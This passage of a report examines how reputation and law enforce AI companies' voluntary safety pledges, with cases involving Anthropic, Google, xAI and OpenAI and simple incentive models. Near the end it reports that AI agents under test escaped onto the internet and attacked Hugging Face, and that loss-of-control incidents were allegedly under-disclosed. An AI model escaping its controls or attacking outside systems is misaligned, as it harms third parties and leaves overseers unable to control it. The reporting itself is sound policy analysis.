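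Both readings could be right, because how much a delay hurts the company is a separate question from how much it helps the world. The harm to the company matters more for Anthropic's reputation, since a sacrifice is evidence of care only if a less careful company would have been unwilling to make it. A six-week delay could seriously hurt a company in a close race. But smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and outsiders don't know how much revenue Anthropic expected to lose.

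The delay is also better evidence that Anthropic is cautious than that it keeps its promises. The February policy did not require it, and Amodei may already have decided on it when he promised on 19 November to pace the company's work. In April, Mowshowitz had set a harder test, writing that he would publicly admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. People could reasonably disagree about whether six weeks is an extended period.

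The delay came 12 days after the critics' statement, but the statement may not have caused it. Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, in response to Coxon's resignation, so he may have been planning something similar for months.

### Google, xAI and OpenAI

Google promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on its significant new models, and it signed the Seoul commitments on transparency the following year. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It published a short summary about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments.

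Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. It had also labelled the first version "experimental", so it could argue that the real release came later. Neither pledge set a deadline for the report, so people could agree on all the dates and still disagree about whether Google had broken its word. Google suffered no obvious loss, and in January 2026 Apple chose its Gemini models to help run a new version of Siri.

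xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a clearer deadline. Like the other Seoul signatories, it owed a safety framework by February 2025. That month it published a draft, which applied only to unspecified future models, and promised a revised version within three months. The date passed in May without a public explanation, as The Midas Project pointed out, and the final framework appeared in August.

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and the company apologised. Within a week, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, and similar ones with Anthropic and Google. In September, the government's purchasing agency made Grok available to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the defence contract, but the government did not withdraw it.

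This case separates two parts of the compliance condition, d and s. Anyone could see that xAI had missed its own deadline, so d was close to 1. But the most important gatekeepers, the officials buying a model, did not react, so s was close to zero for them. Clear wording would not have helped, because they apparently did not treat the missing document as relevant to the purchase.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new superalignment team. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned the same month and wrote that his colleagues had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then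 dissolved the team.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do. In August 2024, after several US senators had asked about the promise, he described it as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. That is a different promise, because "safety efforts" could include work such as filtering the outputs of existing products. Outsiders also can't check it, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it divides its computing power. Under the original wording, the company could also argue that the four years don't end until July 2027.

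OpenAI did lose two researchers to Anthropic. Leike went there to continue the same research, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed that summer to concentrate on alignment. Leike's departure is probably the closest any of these cases comes to a loss caused by a broken pledge, because he gave the missing computing power as one of his reasons. Investors still put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion.

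The researchers who left could punish OpenAI partly because a competitor with a stronger pledge was hiring. Anthropic's change in February 2026 therefore reduced the pressure on other companies as well as on itself, because researchers disappointed with one developer now have fewer places to go.

### The price of keeping a limit

On the day Anthropic released its new policy, Amodei also met Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department). Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and the military was already using its model Claude on classified networks. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth gave it until 27 February to drop them.

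Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on the military. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

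The penalty was large and immediate, even though Anthropic had broken no promise and had kept to limits the department knew about when it signed the contract. The department had an argument about reliability, since a military may not want to depend on a supplier that can object to how it uses a product. That would explain why it ended its own contract, but not why civilian agencies also had to stop using Claude. By Downs and Jones's test, a penalty that reaches so far beyond the disputed use looks like coercion, and so does an ultimatum that Anthropic could have escaped by giving in.

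Other audiences rewarded Anthropic. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic had broken its word on pausing, gave it "meaningful points" for standing up to the department. He has more hope for stands that companies take now than for promises to take them later.

Anthropic's revenue grew so fast that the final cost of the dispute, like the effect of the dropped pledge, is hard to measure. Its executives had told the court that the designation could reduce 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The break with the government was only partial, since Anthropic signed the White House accord in September.

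But Anthropic still considered the risk serious enough to disclose, warning in its October share filing that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. xAI had less to fear from the Department of War. The same week Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, news emerged that xAI had accepted the department's terms and that the department would allow Grok onto its classified systems.

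## What would make reputation weigh more in AI agreements?

Most AI companies that broke or dropped a safety pledge lost little by it. Anyone drafting the next agreement could try to change that by working on the terms of the compliance condition:

G ≤ d × s × L × δ/(1−δ)

As before, G is the gain from a breach, d the chance that others recognise it, s the share of relationships that react, L their yearly value and δ the weight the party gives to the future.

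### Clear duties, audits and official verdicts

A duty with a date and a yes-or-no test raises d. An example is a promise that an outside laboratory will publish its test results a week before each release. Wang and colleagues recommended this kind of precision, and the first deadlines under the White House accord have some of it. But procedures are often the easiest thing to check, so a company may put its effort into punctual reports instead of safer models.

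An independent audit also raises d, by making outsiders more likely to see the conduct at all. In the earlier invented example, the company kept a clearly worded promise because outsiders had an 80% chance of seeing a breach. If the promise covered training inside the company's own data centres, that chance might be only 20% without auditors. The expected loss would then fall from about 130 to about 32, well below the gain of 100, so the company would break the promise.

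Auditors need good access and an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the company. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Legislators have been less willing to insist on audits. An early version of California's AI safety law, SB 53, would have required them from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't require them.

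Inaccurate auditors may be little use. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, modelled a market in which lost reputation is the only sanction. Users decide whether to adopt a developer's product. They can follow a free news outlet that guesses at random, or pay for one that identifies unsafe developers correctly with probability q. It follows from the model's payoffs that safety pays for a developer only if the share of users following the reliable outlet exceeds

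c / ((2q − 1) × b)

where c is the extra cost of safety and b is what the developer earns from each adoption. With the paper's standard values (c = 0.1, b = 0.4, q = 0.9), the share is 31%. If the outlet is right only 60% of the time, the formula gives 125%, so safety doesn't pay even if everyone follows it. Errors do so much damage because they let unsafe developers escape and also punish safe ones.

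In the model, trust also tends to rise and fall in cycles. Once most developers are safe, users stop paying for reliable information, and unsafe developers return. From 38.6% of the starting points tested, the market collapsed, leaving no safe developers and no users adopting anything. The model covers only harm to a product's own users, so it may understate the problem for risks that fall on everyone else. These cycles are a reason to fund auditors permanently, since demand for them is likely to fall when most developers are safe. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) describes a similar lapse among regulators, who invest too little in checking developers when the media already do it well.

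A body with the authority to declare breaches could raise both d and s, because every partner would get the same verdict at the same time. The FATF does something like this for banks, but no one does it for the Seoul commitments. Such a body would need some independence from its members. IMF members rarely punish one another, and governments with their own AI companies might be just as lenient.

### Gatekeepers that use the record

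Even a perfect verdict is of no use if the people who control contracts and licences ignore it, as US officials apparently did when xAI missed its deadline. A government purchasing office could ask every bidder to list its public safety commitments and any finding that it had broken one. That would raise s, and a valuable contract would also raise L. In the invented example, when only half the partners reacted, the gain from a breach exceeded the loss even if everyone recognised the breach. If 60% react, the loss rises to 108, which exceeds the gain.

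Governments may be reluctant to exclude a leading developer, so threats of smaller penalties are easier to believe. Examples include shorter contracts, extra testing before each purchase, or a requirement to pay for an inspector.

From January 2027, New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they build, release or run frontier models in the state, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so a bad compliance record would not make it harder to file.

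### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that promises to hold back only as long as its rivals do gains less from a breach, because the promise lapses when keeping it would hurt most. Conditional promises therefore lower G. They can also lower d, because a company that races ahead can claim that a rival moved first, and outsiders then have to investigate two companies.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into three parts: developers discount the future, ignore some of the danger they create for others, and want to win the contest. Making a promise conditional on what rivals do addresses only the third, so companies that all keep such promises could still move together at a pace too dangerous for the public.

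The condition is hardest to rely on when one party is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were losing were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This was a stylised game, but companies that are behind probably feel the same temptation.

Rivals may slow down without promising to. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, slowing down is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either outcome is possible.

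For a constant risk, both firms do better by pacing together than by racing together if

λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here λ is the yearly risk of disaster once the firms are ahead of safety, g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is how fast both firms' profits grow if they race. Suppose racing raises profits by 4% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Both firms are then better off pacing if the yearly risk is at least 2%. A public promise is probably most useful in the intermediate cases, where each firm would hold back if it expected the other to.

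Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Disclosing internal models would therefore both raise d and lower G. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to states. In its model, an agreement between two equally capable countries holds only if a cheat would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage. Nobody knows enough about the real race to be that exact, but the point about response time doesn't depend on the figure.

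### How large a sanction would voluntary commitments need?

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pledges directly. Two developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in the main example, but may lose all its gains in a disaster.

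Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% and the prize is worth 100 per round of the race. Ignoring the smaller costs and benefits along the way, two safe developers get 50 each, and two unsafe ones get 37.5 each (50 × 1.5 × 0.5). An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 75 on average and leaves its rival with nothing. Both do better if both are safe, yet each is tempted to be unsafe. At this speed, the dilemma exists when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range the developers do better by taking the risk, and above it they choose safety anyway.

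The researchers then let the developers make a mutual pledge before the race. It takes effect only if both agree, and nobody can punish a developer that refuses. If a developer breaks the pledge, either the other developer or an outside institution slows the violator down. The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well.

In the dilemma range, the most successful strategy was often to make the pledge, keep it with partners who also made it, punish those who broke it, and take risks against everyone else. Adding pledges to punishment reduced unsafe behaviour in this range mainly when punishment was inefficient. When risk was low, developers didn't pledge and took risks openly, which the paper counts as a good result because it avoids stifling innovation.

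The sanction in the main example was severe, cutting a cheat's speed by two thirds, from 1.5 to 0.5. Pledges worked best when punishing slowed the punisher by only 0.3. When punishment slowed both sides equally, some developers made the pledge and cheated. An institution that cut the cheat's speed only to 1, the speed of a safe developer, achieved less in the dilemma range.

Han and colleagues suggest that one way to punish a cheat is to damage its public reputation. To match the model's main sanction, the resulting loss of staff, money and chips would have to slow the company by two thirds. No AI company has lost anything like that for breaking a pledge. The model also assumes that developers can see who cheated, and that a disaster harms only those who took the risk. If a disaster could harm the public, leaving low-risk developers free to refuse the pledge might not be such a good result.

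### How law attaches to a voluntary promise

Several laws now let officials or investors act against a company that breaks or misdescribes safety promises whose content it largely chose for itself.

| Law | Duty | Main penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no misleading statements about it | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
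| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, with its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI | Assess and reduce severe risks; following the code is one way to show this | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, with fining powers from August 2026 |
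| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Make no deceptive claims to customers | Usually an order first, then fines of over $50,000 for each violation of it | Federal Trade Commission |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Avoid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders and repayment | State attorney general, among others |
| US securities law | Make no materially false or misleading statements to investors | Civil penalties and damages | Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors |

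SB 53 covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law punishes companies much more for breaking commitments than for withdrawing them. A company can be fined for acting against its framework, but if it rewrites the framework first, it only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge. The law also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith from its ban on misleading statements.

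New York's law is similar. The main duty, as Davis Polk summarises it, is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that private citizens can't sue under the law. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the department could make vague duties more precise without a new law.

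In Europe, a company that signs the code gets a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Breaking the code isn't an offence in itself, but a company that ignores it risks losing that advantage. Companies can also cite their signatures when arguing about other laws. OpenAI (2025) wrote to California in August 2025 that it intended to sign, and recommended that the state avoid duplicating such rules.

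Laws on deception apply to what a company says about its conduct. A company that claims to test every model before release but doesn't may have deceived its customers, even though no law required the tests. But if it openly stops testing, it may not have broken these laws.

Securities law works similarly for listed companies, including Anthropic since November 2026. The sums could be much larger than a fine under SB 53. If a false safety claim came to light and Anthropic's value fell by 1% from its first-day close of $1.75 trillion, shareholders would lose $17.5 billion. They could recover only the losses they tied to the false claim. Courts often dismiss vague optimism as "puffery" that no sensible investor would rely on. Amodei's promise to take "as long as is necessary" could be too vague to sue over, but a false statement that a particular test had taken place would be easier to challenge.

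### The complaints against OpenAI

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the model had crossed that threshold and OpenAI had apparently not put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026) and said it had clarified this in the model's safety report.

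Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires companies to do little more than follow a plan they chose themselves. His group also argued that OpenAI should have settled the meaning of its rule before the release. That seems fair, since a company that interprets its own rule once the rule becomes inconvenient can excuse almost anything.

The Midas Project made a second complaint in September that is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It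 had assessed the models under an older framework, which doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied.

Neither complaint had led to a public ruling or penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Fortune reported that after the first complaint, the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

California did sue OpenAI on 16 November, over a different event. In July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its title page cites the state's laws on unfair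 competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

One reason may be that SB 53 is poorly suited to the attack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the attack and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Under SB 53, a loss of control that doesn't kill or injure anyone is reportable only if it meets another part of the law's definition of an incident.

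OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has not yet decided whether the company's assurances were misleading. If it finds they were, the case will be strong evidence that officials can enforce a voluntary safety promise through ordinary consumer law.

### Where reputation ends and law begins

A fine hurts a company even if nobody trusts it any less, so it isn't a reputational penalty. It adds a separate term to the compliance condition, equal to the chance of a fine multiplied by its size. That term is tiny for the largest developers under SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

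A court's finding of breach could matter more than the money the company has to pay, because it raises d for everyone who hears of it. Customers or purchasing officers who ignored a watchdog may take a judge more seriously. If they then leave because they trust the company less, that is a reputational penalty, but if a law forces them to leave whatever they believe, it is legal enforcement. Many real cases will mix the two, as with the FATF's lists.

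A developer that wins in court can also use the verdict to answer its critics. This is valuable if the accusation was wrong, but unfortunate if the developer won on a technicality.

### What a strict promise costs

If companies lose more by breaking a promise, they will promise less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that signing a pledge earns a company goodwill worth 30, and the company sees a 10% chance of having to break the pledge later. If it would lose 100 by breaking the pledge, the expected loss is 10 and it signs. If it would lose 500, the expected loss is 50, so it stays out or asks for weaker wording.

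SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because they choose most of the content of their frameworks. A developer that promises outside testing of every model can be fined for skipping one test, which a developer that promised less could skip without penalty. Laws against deception have the same weakness, since making no specific claims is safest.

Lawmakers made similar concessions. California cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In New York, the first version of the RAISE Act set penalties of up to $30 million, required a yearly independent audit and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version lowered the penalties and removed the audit requirement and the ban.

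Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described this trade-off in 1996. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement gives its members more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. Without strong enforcement, governments tend to settle for shallow agreements, which are easy to keep. The Seoul commitments fit this description fairly well, since the duty that companies kept most visibly, publishing a document, was also one of the least demanding.

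The usual reply is that modest promises build the trust needed for larger ones. The ozone treaties are a good example. In 1985 governments agreed to little more than research and cooperation. In 1987 they promised to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1990 to phase them out. Trust was only part of the explanation, though. The scientific evidence also became more alarming, and industry developed substitutes.

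Observers also learn very little from kept promises that are too modest. Suppose they think a company is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable company keeps an easy promise 99% of the time and an unreliable one 95% of the time. Observers would have to see 34 kept promises in a row before they thought the company was more than 80% likely to be reliable. If the promise is harder, so that a reliable company keeps it 90% of the time and an unreliable one 40%, two kept promises are enough.

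A sensible agreement might therefore start with moderately demanding duties and state in advance when they become stricter. It could begin with outside testing, then add disclosure of internal models, and only later add release delays. However, the ozone treaties took five years to get from research to a phase-out, and AI developers may not have that long. Anthropic also moved in the opposite direction, from a strict pledge to a weaker one.

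### Repairing a damaged reputation

Agreements also need a way for violators to regain trust. A company that can never regain its partners' trust has little reason to keep its remaining promises. But making trust easy to regain weakens the deterrent. In the invented example, the violator loses 180 if it is excluded permanently, but only about 49 if it is excluded for three years. To outweigh a gain of 100, exclusion would have to last eight years, even if everyone recognised the breach and reacted to it.

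Partners could instead make a company's return depend on evidence that it will comply. An apology softened the public's reaction in Tingley and Tomz's experiment, but an unreliable company can apologise as easily as a reliable one. The violator would be more convincing if it accepted terms that a company planning to cheat again would want to avoid, such as permanent inspectors or an agreed fine for the next breach. Partners could then restore access in stages as the company kept a series of fairly demanding promises.

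OpenAI has tried some of this since the attack on Hugging Face. It published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Supporting a stricter law is better evidence of reform than an apology because OpenAI would have to obey it, though its competitors would too.

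Disclosure repairs trust only if people believe it is complete. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that California's attorney general alleges OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. If that is true, people who had begun to trust OpenAI again because of its reports have reason to doubt the next one.
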